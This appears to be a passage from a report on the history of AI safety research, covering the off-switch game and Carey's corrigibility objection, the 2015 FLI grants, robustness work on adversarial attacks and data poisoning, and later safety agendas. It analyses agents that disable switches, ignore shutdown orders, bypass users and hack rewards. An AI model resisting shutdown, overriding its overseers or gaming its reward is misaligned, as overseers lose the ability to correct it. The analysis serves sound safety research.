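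The agent's confidence matters even more. In the next table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20, and only the probability that the action is good changes.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | No such value |

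An agent that is certain gains nothing by asking a person and loses something if the person might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes, using a different model, that when people are imperfectly rational, an agent will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. Sometimes a confident agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. Designers can't solve the problem by making every agent extremely uncertain, because such agents would be of little use.

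Neth points out that the result also depends on the agent hearing the person correctly. In one example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel, and it believes the booking's value to the customer is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Because the difference is so small, asking stops being worthwhile if the assistant mistakes yes for no, or the reverse, just over 1 percent of the time.

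The agent may also have information that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user can observe whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant can observe which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

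| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So the user benefits when the assistant sometimes bypasses them, even though they are perfectly rational. Telling the user which code the assistant has would remove the need for this, but Garber and colleagues show that in some games, giving the person only part of the missing information makes the agent defer less.

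Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent in their game can learn about the person's wishes only by deferring. If it had another way to learn them, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both where the agent gets its information and how accurately it judges its own uncertainty.

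### Carey's objection and the replies

The off-switch game is based on a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the game's result holds only if programmers have given the agent correct beliefs about what people might want.

One of Carey's examples is a sign error, which in the game above might make the agent count the outcome of −20 as +20. It would then value acting at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, although the true value is still −2. The agent is still uncertain, but only about which of two apparently good outcomes will occur. By its estimates, a sensible person would have no reason to stop it, so it treats an order to shut down as a mistake. If it expects even a small chance of such a mistaken order, it prefers to act without asking.

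Soares and colleagues had already made a similar point with an imagined agent that maximizes people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain how to do so. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people.

In Carey's own game, the system has a 10 percent chance of a sign error. In half of those cases, the error leads to a loss of 50. The average result is negative whatever the users order, including a shutdown, because the faulty system ignores them. If programmers hard-code the system to obey shutdown orders, the users can average +0.9, but the average becomes negative again if the faulty system can avoid situations in which those orders work. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The seL4 proof suggests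 that engineers could verify such a module. They would also have to ensure that the system has no incentive to remove it, a problem that Soares and colleagues left open.

*Should Robots be Obedient?*, co-written by three of the researchers behind the off-switch game, addressed incorrect models a few months before Carey's paper. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something people care about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant factors. They therefore recommend models that include too much rather than too little. They also propose a trial period in which the robot follows every order and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably wrong and it should go on obeying.

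Carey replies that some errors would pass this test. Suppose the robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. Its predictions will look correct whenever people choose the good one, but after the trial period it may always choose the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument, which Russell has answered in an exchange reported in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Yudkowsky argues that an uncertain agent does best to refuse shutdown, learn all it can from people and then pursue whatever it concludes they want. If its method of learning is slightly wrong, its conclusion will be wrong too, and by then it will have no uncertainty left to make it defer.

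Russell replied that learning values is still easier than writing them all down, much as it is easier to write a procedure for finding square roots than to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number. He also said the agent would still accept shutdown, because it would start with weak assumptions and settle on its beliefs only gradually. Yudkowsky agreed that learning a rule is progress, but he did not agree that it makes an agent with a wrong rule any easier to shut down.

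Weak initial assumptions let evidence correct an agent's bad first guess, but they don't protect against errors in how the agent interprets that evidence. Carey's examples include such errors. The off-switch theorem explains why a well-designed agent would accept correction, but people most need to be able to correct agents that are badly designed.

### A fourth part of robustness or a fallback?

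Carey describes the shutdown button as a last resort when all other assurances have failed. On this view, control is a fallback for failures of verification, validity and security. Control helps only if people notice that something is wrong, and Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warn in the UK AI Security Institute report *Loss of Oversight* that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

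People would want control even over a system with no defects, because they may change their minds about what it should do or know something that it doesn't. Control also has its own technical problems, such as when to hand over control, and engineers have to design for them before anything goes wrong. That work raises the other three categories again, since engineers have to verify that a stop button works, decide what stopping should mean for a crane with a load in the air, and prevent unauthorized people from pressing the button.

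Control is a more useful fallback when it fails independently of the other safeguards. Suppose those safeguards fail in one run out of 1,000, and the stop mechanism fails in one run out of ten. If the failures are independent, harm occurs in one run out of 10,000. If every error that defeats the safeguards also defeats the stop mechanism, harm occurs in one run out of 1,000, the same as with no stop mechanism. If an agent defers to people only because of its beliefs about human values, an error in those beliefs can make it both choose a harmful action and ignore the order to stop. A separate shutdown module doesn't depend on those beliefs, so such an error wouldn't make it fail unless the agent disabled it.

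## The 2015 grants and what they produced

In July 2015, six months after it released the research priorities, FLI chose 37 teams to receive about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk's $10 million donation. The projects ranged from theorem proving to tax policy. Just over half the money went to work that fits one of the four categories in the priorities document. Only about an eighth went to robustness in the narrower, machine-learning sense.

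### The call and the awards

The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), lists the four categories as its computer science topics, alongside topics in law and ethics, economics, and education. Researchers could apply for a project grant of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, or for a center grant of up to about $1.5 million to set up an AI policy institute. FLI expected to spend about half of the money on computer science, 20 percent on policy, 15 percent on law, ethics and economics, and 15 percent on education.

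Projects had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was in 2015, though a near-term problem also qualified if solving it was likely to be an important first step. The program was meant to "complement, not supplement" ordinary research funding, so good candidates were generally projects that the US National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA or a company laboratory would be unlikely to fund. Whether the research would have gone ahead without the grant was therefore a fairly clear test for later evaluators to apply.

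According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), about 300 researchers requested $105 million in total, and the institute had 16 reviewers. About one in eight applicants received a grant.

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after deciding there were more good proposals than FLI could afford. Musk's contribution to the round was capped at $6 million, and FLI had to spend it at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year grant would use only the first year's money, so FLI could not spend its whole budget if it funded any short projects. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction, and its staff also helped spread some short projects over a longer period.

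Open Philanthropy also gained some influence over the selection. One of its advisors, Dario Amodei, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals that probably would not otherwise have reached the second round. Ten of them advanced to that round, and four won grants.

Sources differ on how much FLI awarded. The annual report gives $7.1 million, but the individual awards it lists add up to $6,704,830. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The $7.1 million figure may describe the money available, since $6 million plus Open Philanthropy's contribution is about $7.19 million.

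FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and 10 of the 32 project grants were below that amount, the smallest being $20,000. Katja Grace's forecasting project, AI Impacts, received $49,310. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this, together with $8,700 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might be one reason, and that the withdrawals might partly explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners.

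### Sorting the awards by category

FLI did not label the awards by category, so any sorting involves some judgment. The table below assigns each award in full to one category, according to the main question in the project's published summary:

- Verification covers projects on showing that a system keeps to a stated property, including systems that modify themselves.
- Validity covers learning human values, machine ethics, the foundations of decision-making, and what a system does when its designers' assumptions fail.
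- Security covers attackers and also AI systems that misbehave, because the priorities document places containment there.
- Control covers people's ability to understand, oversee and correct a system in use.

| Category | Awards | Amount | Share | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5 | $784,213 | 12% | Aiken, Ermon, Kumar, Platzer, Steunebrink |
| Validity | 13 | $2,424,138 | 36% | Conitzer, Dietterich, Evans, Fallenstein, Herd, Li, Liang, Ouyang, Rossi, Russell, Sotala, Weld, Ziebart |
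| Security | 2 | $148,532 | 2% | Rubinstein, Weller |
| Control | 3 | $386,918 | 6% | Christiano, Roff, Veloso |
| None of the four | 14 | $2,961,029 | 44% | Asaro, Baum, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Parkes, Salamon, Selman, Steinhardt, Vardi, Wallach, Webb, Wellman, Wooldridge |

When Musk made the donation, CSER (2015) expected a majority of the money to go to technical AI research. By this count, the four categories received 56 percent. Validity received more than the other three combined, mostly for projects on human values and ethics. The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell for work on inferring people's preferences from their behavior.

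Several awards could fit in other categories. Benja Fallenstein's $250,000 project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) included work on corrigible agents, which is a control problem. This report counts the project under validity because most of its other topics concern the foundations of decision-making and whether a goal still makes sense when a system's picture of the world changes. Moving it would raise control's share to about 9 percent. Heather Roff's study of meaningful human control over weapons is as much about international policy as about control. Thomas Dietterich wanted systems that notice unexpected changes and then "turn to humans for help," which addresses a validity problem through human control. Validity would remain the largest category after any of these moves.

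The awards outside the four categories mostly concern society rather than any particular system. More than half of that money, $1.5 million, went to a policy research center run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge, the only center to receive a grant. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant would make the Future of Humanity Institute the largest institute of its kind. Four smaller awards went to forecasting and choosing research strategies. Peter Asaro studied legal liability, Michael Webb studied how to tax and redistribute income in an automated economy, and Michael Wooldridge's team worked on a code of ethics for AI researchers. Conferences and education received $448,807, or about 7 percent of the total, less than half the share FLI had expected for education alone.

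David Parkes and Michael Wellman each received $200,000 for technical work that also falls outside the scheme. Parkes studied how to design rules for large numbers of AI systems with different owners, and Wellman studied trading programs in financial markets. Thousands of trading programs could each meet their specifications, do what their owners want, resist attackers and have a working off switch, but still crash the market if they respond to falling prices by selling. The four categories deal with one system at a time, so a problem that arises only between systems doesn't clearly fit any of them.

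### Grants for learned models

Five projects were mainly about how learned models behave on shifted, unusual or hostile inputs. Percy Liang received $255,160, Thomas Dietterich $200,000, Brian Ziebart $134,247, Fuxin Li $121,642 and Benjamin Rubinstein $98,532. These grants total $809,581, or 12 percent of the money awarded. Adding Alex Aiken's $100,813 for proving machine-learning software correct raises the share to about 14 percent. Among the published project summaries, only Li's and Kaj Sotala's single out deep learning. Sotala received $20,000 to study whether AI systems can learn concepts the way people do.

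*AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) describes a three-part plan. Liang's group would train models to do as well as possible under the worst conditions in a chosen "safe" family, instead of under one fixed set of conditions. The group would also look for ways to learn the process behind the data rather than only the right outputs. Finally, it would test at run time whether a model's assumptions still hold, and switch to a fallback if they don't. These run-time tests resemble the monitors that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed nine years later in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

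Ziebart's approach was also pessimistic. A classifier trained on daylight pictures is often very confident about night pictures, although it has seen nothing like them. Ziebart proposed finding the answers that would be worst for the classifier while still fitting the training data, then making the prediction that does best against them. The prediction can be confident near familiar examples, where the data rule out most bad cases, but it stays highly uncertain far from them, where almost anything remains possible.

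Li wanted to estimate how far a new picture is from the small region of possible pictures on which a network works well, so that a robot could avoid acting on a doubtful prediction. Li's summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* also mentions adversarial examples.

Rubinstein was the only grantee who mainly studied attackers who manipulate a learning system. The project treated evading a model and poisoning its training data as optimization problems, in which the attacker looks for the change to the input or the training data that does the most damage. Rubinstein planned to solve these problems with automatic differentiation, which calculates how small changes to the values in a program affect its result. People who test neural networks now routinely search for adversarial examples this way.

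Aiken's project addressed programming errors in AI software. Such software often "seems" to work despite a mistake, performing only a little worse than it should, so ordinary tests may miss the mistake. Aiken proposed to prove that several standard programs for reasoning about probabilities follow the laws of probability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* names four algorithms and notes that each needs its own definition of correctness and its own area of mathematics.

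### Estimating errors without labels

FLI lists 43 publications from the grants up to 2016. One of them, *Unsupervised Risk Estimation* (2016) by Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang, deals with estimating how often a model is wrong when there are no labels to check it against. For example, a company that brings its pedestrian detector to a new city can collect plenty of data there, but it can't tell how often the detector is wrong unless someone labels the data.

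Steinhardt and Liang showed how to estimate a model's error rate on new data if the input has three parts, or "views," that are independent of each other once the true label is fixed. Their method does not otherwise require the new data to resemble the training data.

A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose a camera, a radar and a heat sensor each have their own classifier that answers "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian." Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be their unknown error rates, and suppose each is equally likely to err in either direction. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree at a rate of

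a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂.

Rearranging this gives 2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). If c₁₂ stands for 2a₁₂ − 1, and likewise for the other pairs, then

(1 − 2e₁)² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃.

Everything on the right side of the equation can be measured without labels. If the camera and radar agree 74 percent of the time, the camera and heat sensor 66 percent, and the radar and heat sensor 62 percent, the right side is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. Taking the square root gives 1 − 2e₁ = 0.8, so the camera's error rate is 10 percent. The same calculation gives 20 percent for the radar and 30 percent for the heat sensor.

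The equation has a second solution, in which the camera is wrong 90 percent of the time, the radar 80 percent and the heat sensor 70 percent. Agreement alone can't rule this out, so someone has to assume that the classifiers do better than chance. The paper extends the idea to more than two classes and to several measures of error. Its estimate can also be used for training when there are no labels.

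The formula's weakest assumption is that the sensors make errors independently. If the camera and radar each have an error rate of 20 percent but always make the same mistakes, they agree 100 percent of the time, and the formula gives both an error rate of zero. Real sensors share some causes of failure, such as a parked van hiding a pedestrian.

Later methods are easier to apply because they don't need three views. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), by Saurabh Garg and colleagues, estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence. If a model gets 90 percent of its labeled test examples right, the method finds the confidence level that 90 percent of its predictions on them exceed. If only 70 percent of predictions in the new city exceed that level, the method estimates the accuracy there at 70 percent. Garg and colleagues reported estimates two to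 four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also proved that no method can work for every kind of shift, so the newer methods also depend on assumptions, which are often harder to state than the independence of three sensors.

### Answering only when certain

Fereshte Khani, Martin Rinard and Percy Liang took a stricter approach in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision* (2016). Their system either gives an answer guaranteed to be correct or declines to answer. It considers every rule that fits the training data and answers only if all of them agree.

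They applied this to translating questions into database queries. Suppose the training data contain only three questions with their translations: "capital of Texas," "capital of Utah" and "rivers in Utah." The system then receives "rivers in Texas." In terms of the words involved,

rivers in Texas = rivers in Utah − capital of Utah + capital of Texas.

If each word always contributes the same symbols to the query, the same sum gives the correct query for the new question. The system can answer even though the training data don't show whether "capital" or "of" stands for the capital, because every possible assignment gives the same result here. It gives no translation for "rivers in Maine" because nothing in its data shows what "Maine" stands for.

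Infinitely many rules fit, but the system has to check only two, chosen at random. If the rules disagree about a question at all, two random ones will almost certainly disagree. The guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the questions. Kumar reports that the method worked on a standard set of questions about US geography.

The guarantee holds only if some rule of the permitted kind fits all the data. No rule may fit if a training example has the wrong translation or a word's meaning changes with context. For example, "largest" might refer to area in one question and population in another. Language models have since replaced such purpose-built translators for most uses. They can handle far more varied questions, but nobody can guarantee that a language model will decline to answer whenever it would be wrong.

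### Recognizing unusual inputs

Dietterich's project began with anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs that differ from normal ones. *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection* (2016), by Md Amran Siddiqui, Dietterich and colleagues, examines how much normal data a detector needs to be reliable.

A pattern here is a yes-or-no property of an observation, such as "the engine is hot and the oil pressure is low." The detector counts how often each pattern occurs in N normal observations, and later flags any observation that matches a rare one. Let |H| be the number of patterns. A standard inequality shows that all the measured frequencies will be within ε/2 of the true ones, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

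N ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2|H|/δ).

With 1,000 patterns and ε and δ of 0.01, the detector needs about 244,000 observations. With a million patterns it needs only about 382,000, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of patterns. The result guarantees that a detector meant to catch every pattern that occurs less than 1 percent of the time will do so, and that it won't flag an observation whose patterns all occur more than 2 percent of the time. It may or may not flag an observation whose rarest pattern falls between those limits.

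This is the same "probably approximately correct" framework that the priorities document discusses for ordinary learning, and its numbers are much more usable here. But rare observations can be harmless, and a new danger may match only common patterns. The designers also have to choose the patterns, which is feasible for engine readings and very hard for pictures.

Research on detecting unfamiliar pictures has mostly moved to deep networks, with mixed results. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained networks to estimate the probability of a picture and found that some assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the animals and vehicles in their training data. Dietterich and Alexander Guyer argued in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022) that detectors based on deep networks mainly respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. Such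 a detector could fail to flag a strange vehicle if it has ordinary wheels and windows.

### Two later papers with less certain funding

FLI's publication list stops in 2016, so it is unclear whether its grants funded some of the better-known later work from the same research groups. In July 2017, Open Philanthropy began a separate four-year grant of $1,337,600 to Liang's group, more than five times what Liang had received from FLI. FLI's multi-year grants ran until the end of August 2018, so the two sources of funding overlapped for about a year.

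*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang, appeared in January 2018. The largest change an attacker can make to a linear classifier's score can be calculated directly from its weights. In a network with a hidden layer, the attacker's changes can also switch neurons on or off, so finding the exact worst case would mean searching an enormous number of on-off combinations.

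Raghunathan and colleagues replaced this search with a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. Its answer may be too high but is never too low. If even this overestimate is too small to change the predicted digit, no attack of that size can change it. They also trained the network to keep the overestimate small. For the resulting network, which classified handwritten digits, they proved that no attack changing each pixel by up to 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white, could push the error rate on the test digits above 35 percent.

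Other researchers soon improved on that figure. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reduced the guaranteed maximum to 5.8 percent for attacks of the same size. Later in 2018, Sven Gowal and colleagues reached 2.2 percent by propagating simple ranges through the network. These ranges are looser than a semidefinite program's bounds for most networks, but they take little computation, and training can adapt a network to them. Progress has been much slower on color photographs, as the results for CIFAR-10 in the 2026 verification competition show.

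*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems with Formal Mathematics* (2017), by Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill, closely resembles Aiken's proposal and comes from the same university. It is about the software that trains a model. This software has to calculate the *gradient*, which describes how the model's error would change if each parameter changed slightly. For models that use random numbers, it can only estimate the gradient from samples. If a programmer gets one sign wrong in this calculation, the model may still train, but badly, and the programmer may blame the data.

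Selsam and colleagues wrote Certigrad, a training program, in Lean and proved that its estimates equal the true gradient on average. They used it to train a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, with results comparable to TensorFlow, Google's widely used software. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program runs with rounded numbers. Certigrad showed that verified training was practical for a research model, though most developers still use unverified software.

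### Would the research have happened anyway?

FLI mostly judged the program by how much it produced. Its 2015 annual report credits the conference, open letters and grants with helping to bring the field into the mainstream. Paper counts are easier to check than that claim, but they don't show whether the papers would have been written without the grants.

The most detailed evaluation comes from Open Philanthropy, which reviewed the program after a year and a half and reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organized or attended. The paper count is somewhat high, because FLI's list of 43 includes preprints and a 2013 technical report on self-improving systems, which predates the call for proposals by more than a year.

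Open Philanthropy's staff thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. They judged nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the program. But they thought eight grantees in the effective altruism community, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects anyway. They said much the same of at least some of the six policy and strategy projects. They had little confidence in these judgments because they hadn't examined the projects in depth.

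Their main lesson supports the objection. They had become more concerned that researchers might describe a proposal as AI safety and then continue work they would have done anyway. Outsiders can find it hard to tell when this has happened. André Platzer, for example, used a $200,000 grant to extend KeYmaera, an existing tool for proving properties of computer-controlled machines such as cars and aircraft. Platzer had already used it to analyze an aircraft collision avoidance system, and the grant was for reducing the large amount of work this kind of analysis took. The research was relevant to verification and also a natural next step for Platzer's group.

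The evaluators were not fully independent. Daniel Dewey, a co-author of the priorities document, had helped FLI run the grant competition before joining Open Philanthropy and taking part in the review. Steinhardt was a grantee and one of Open Philanthropy's advisors, and FLI staff saw the review before publication. The review is still fairly critical, given those connections. Comparing the winners with the applicants who narrowly missed out would provide better evidence, but Open Philanthropy couldn't make the rejected proposals public.

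About eight projects were below the cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. So the extra money probably bought some useful research, although FLI might have funded a few of these projects anyway by cutting other grants.

The case for a larger effect rests on the program's influence on the field as a whole. It gave established researchers a reason to consider safety and made the subject look more respectable to their colleagues. Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang and others organized a workshop on reliable machine learning at a major conference in June 2016, on topics including adversarial attacks and how to guarantee that a learned system meets its specification. Russell's project produced the framework behind the off-switch game. Amodei, Steinhardt and another grantee, Paul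 Christiano, later co-wrote the 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Russell also persuaded the NSF to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. The NSF official had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, so some of the credit belongs to the letter rather than the grants.

Deep learning was growing quickly in these years, and its weaknesses would have attracted researchers without FLI, so the program probably contributed only modestly to the technical results. It likely did more to bring people together early, at a cost that was small even for academic research. Open Philanthropy put the average budget for many of the three-year projects at around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student.

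### The 2018 round

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened a second competition in December 2017 and restricted it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks or learn to do so. FLI explained in *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) that many new groups and funders had entered the field since 2015, but most focused on present-day machine learning. Applicants now had to show that their work was about AGI or a necessary step toward making it safe. The expected share for computer science and related technical fields rose from about half to 70 percent.

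The new rules also addressed the complaint about relabeled research. FLI described recasting an existing research program to fit the call as "fishing for money" and said it would not fund such proposals or renew any it had funded by mistake.

In 2015, FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's donation on the most promising areas. In 2018, it awarded half of that, $2 million, to ten projects, which Conn (2018) lists in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*. The largest grants, $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe for research on AI governance and to Marcus Hutter for a mathematical study of how to control a universal AI. Other grants funded work on learning human preferences, cooperation between agents, and how to discourage developers from cutting corners on safety in a race.

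Stefano Ermon and Owain Evans won grants in both rounds. Ermon's first project was about guarantees for probability calculations, and his second about inferring the values of several agents at once. Evans moved from inferring people's preferences to splitting hard questions into parts that people can check. None of the ten project titles mentions distribution shift, adversarial examples or the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

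## How later laboratory agendas defined robustness

By 2018, distribution shift and adversarial examples had become ordinary topics in machine-learning research. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers at Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities published safety agendas, which list "robustness" as one of several problems.

Russell and colleagues had used "robustness" for the whole field, including verification, validity, security and control. In the narrower machine-learning sense, a system is robust if it keeps working when its inputs change. A delivery robot that cuts across flower beds as reliably in fog as in sunshine is robust in this sense but not in the 2015 sense, because people don't want it to drive over the flower beds. A robot that has the right goal but gets lost in fog isn't robust in either sense.

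### A narrower use in 2015

Two people who had commented on the priorities document were already using the narrow sense. Thomas Dietterich was then president of AAAI, and Eric Horvitz was a former president. On January 26, 2015, two weeks after the open letter, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote about the subject on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium. Their fuller list of risks is in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, an article published that October. It has five classes:

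- *Bugs* are programming errors in AI software. This class also covers learned systems that misbehave and systems that meet situations nobody foresaw.
- *Cybersecurity* covers attacks on AI systems, including attacks that manipulate their training data.
- The *Sorcerer's Apprentice* problem is a system that follows an instruction too literally. A passenger asks a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles per hour.
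- *Shared autonomy* covers handovers between people and machines, such as a pilot taking over from an autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing.
- *Socioeconomic impacts* include effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

Dietterich and Horvitz address robustness in their discussion of bugs. They want cars, home robots and online services to perform well "even when they receive surprising or confusing inputs." They suggest that this may require a second process that monitors the system, compares its behavior with the designer's intentions, and intervenes or raises an alarm if the two differ.

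They wrote the list to draw attention to near-term risks, because people were starting to rely on automated systems for high-stakes decisions. They also wanted research on losing control of very capable machines, even if the chance was very small, but they didn't list that as a separate category.

### Accidents and unfamiliar data

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) covers only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper describes five problems, using the example of an office-cleaning robot, and sorts them by where the design process went wrong.

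| What went wrong | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The designer chose the wrong objective | Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is faster than going around it |
| | Reward hacking | The robot covers a mess so that it can no longer see it |
| The right objective is too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | The robot can't ask people about every object before throwing it away |
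| The objective is right, but learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | The robot tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| | Robustness to distributional shift | The robot uses harsh factory cleaning methods in an office |

Robustness is therefore one of five problems, and it has a fairly exact definition. A model learns from data with one distribution, p₀, and people use it on data with another, p\*. It is robust if it often performs well on p\* and detects when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request help. A speech recognizer trained on clear recordings may fail both parts of this definition by making many mistakes on noisy recordings and often giving its wrong transcriptions high confidence.

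Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on right away with modern machine learning. They thought arguments about superintelligent machines tended to become speculative and imprecise. Sorting accidents by their origin also helps a designer work out what to repair. The designer can rewrite a wrong objective, or give a robot that misjudges an unfamiliar office better data or a better way to detect when its judgments are unreliable.

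### Separating robustness from goals

Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) proposed a way to tell robustness problems from specification problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They built a set of small games in which an agent moves around a grid. Each game has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. The problem is one of specification if the reward and the hidden score disagree, and one of robustness if they agree but the agent still does badly.

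In one game, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. After training, the researchers move the safe path by one square. Falling in lowers both the reward and the hidden score, so this game tests robustness. In another game, the agent is supposed to drive a boat around a track and earns points for entering certain squares. It can earn them by moving back and forth over one square without finishing a lap. The reward is then high but the hidden score is low, so this game tests specification.

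In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues on DeepMind's safety team added a third category, assurance, to specification and robustness in *Building Safe Artificial Intelligence*. Specification concerns whether a system's behavior matches what its operators really want. Robustness concerns whether the system stays within safe limits under disturbances such as a distribution shift or an attack. Assurance concerns whether people can monitor the system and enforce limits on it while it runs. The team gave assurance its own category because even careful designers rarely get everything right from the start.

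They also split specification into three levels. The *ideal* specification is what people wish for, the *design* specification is what engineers use to build the system, such as a reward function, and the *revealed* specification is what the finished system appears to pursue. The boat's design specification didn't match the ideal one. An agent with a well-designed reward can also learn to pursue something else, which creates a gap between the design and revealed specifications.

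CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, uses DeepMind's three categories in a series of introductory briefs on AI safety.

### Adversaries and rare events

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave robustness equal rank with three other problems. Its authors were from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI.

- Robustness means building models that withstand adversaries, unusual situations and *Black Swans*, which are rare events with very large effects that lie outside past experience.
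- Monitoring means detecting misuse, judging when to trust a model's predictions, and finding abilities or hidden flaws that its developers don't know about.
- Alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely.
- Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers in a model's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by institutions.

Hendrycks and colleagues define robustness more broadly than *Concrete Problems* does, because they include attackers. Their definition is also more demanding. They argue that matching human performance isn't enough, because people handle rare events badly too, as in the 2008 financial crisis. They also count the 2010 "flash crash" as a failure of robustness, since each automated trading system faced market conditions it couldn't handle. The systems overreacted to one another and wiped out about a trillion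 dollars of stock value within minutes. The crash doesn't fit clearly into any of the 2015 categories.

Hendrycks's team defines robustness more narrowly than Amodei and colleagues in one respect. Amodei and colleagues require a robust model to detect when it is performing badly. Hendrycks's team classifies most work on a model's confidence as monitoring, because human operators use that confidence to decide when to override the model. The two groups therefore disagree about what robustness covers, even in its narrow sense.

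The areas are divided so that each should catch failures that get past the others. A model with good objectives can still fail in a Black Swan event, and an attacker can still break into the computer it runs on. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a study by Google DeepMind and outside researchers, notes that the 2021 agenda defines safety more broadly than *Concrete Problems* because it includes monitoring and the effects of the wider system.

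### The 2015 categories in the later schemes

The next table shows where the later agendas placed the topics from each of the four 2015 categories. The last row lists parts of those agendas that have no clear counterpart in any 2015 category.

| 2015 category | Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015 | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | DeepMind, 2018 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Bugs | No counterpart | One method within robustness | Certified defenses, within robustness |
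| Validity | Sorcerer's Apprentice; surprising inputs, under bugs | Side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, distributional shift | Specification; distribution shift, under robustness | Alignment; unusual inputs, under robustness |
| Security | Cybersecurity | No counterpart | Attacks, under robustness; containment, under assurance | Attacks, under robustness; backdoors, under monitoring; cyberattacks, under systemic safety |
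| Control | Shared autonomy | No category; partly scalable oversight | Assurance | Monitoring, in part |
| None of the four | Socioeconomic impacts | Safe exploration | None | Tools for forecasting and political decisions |

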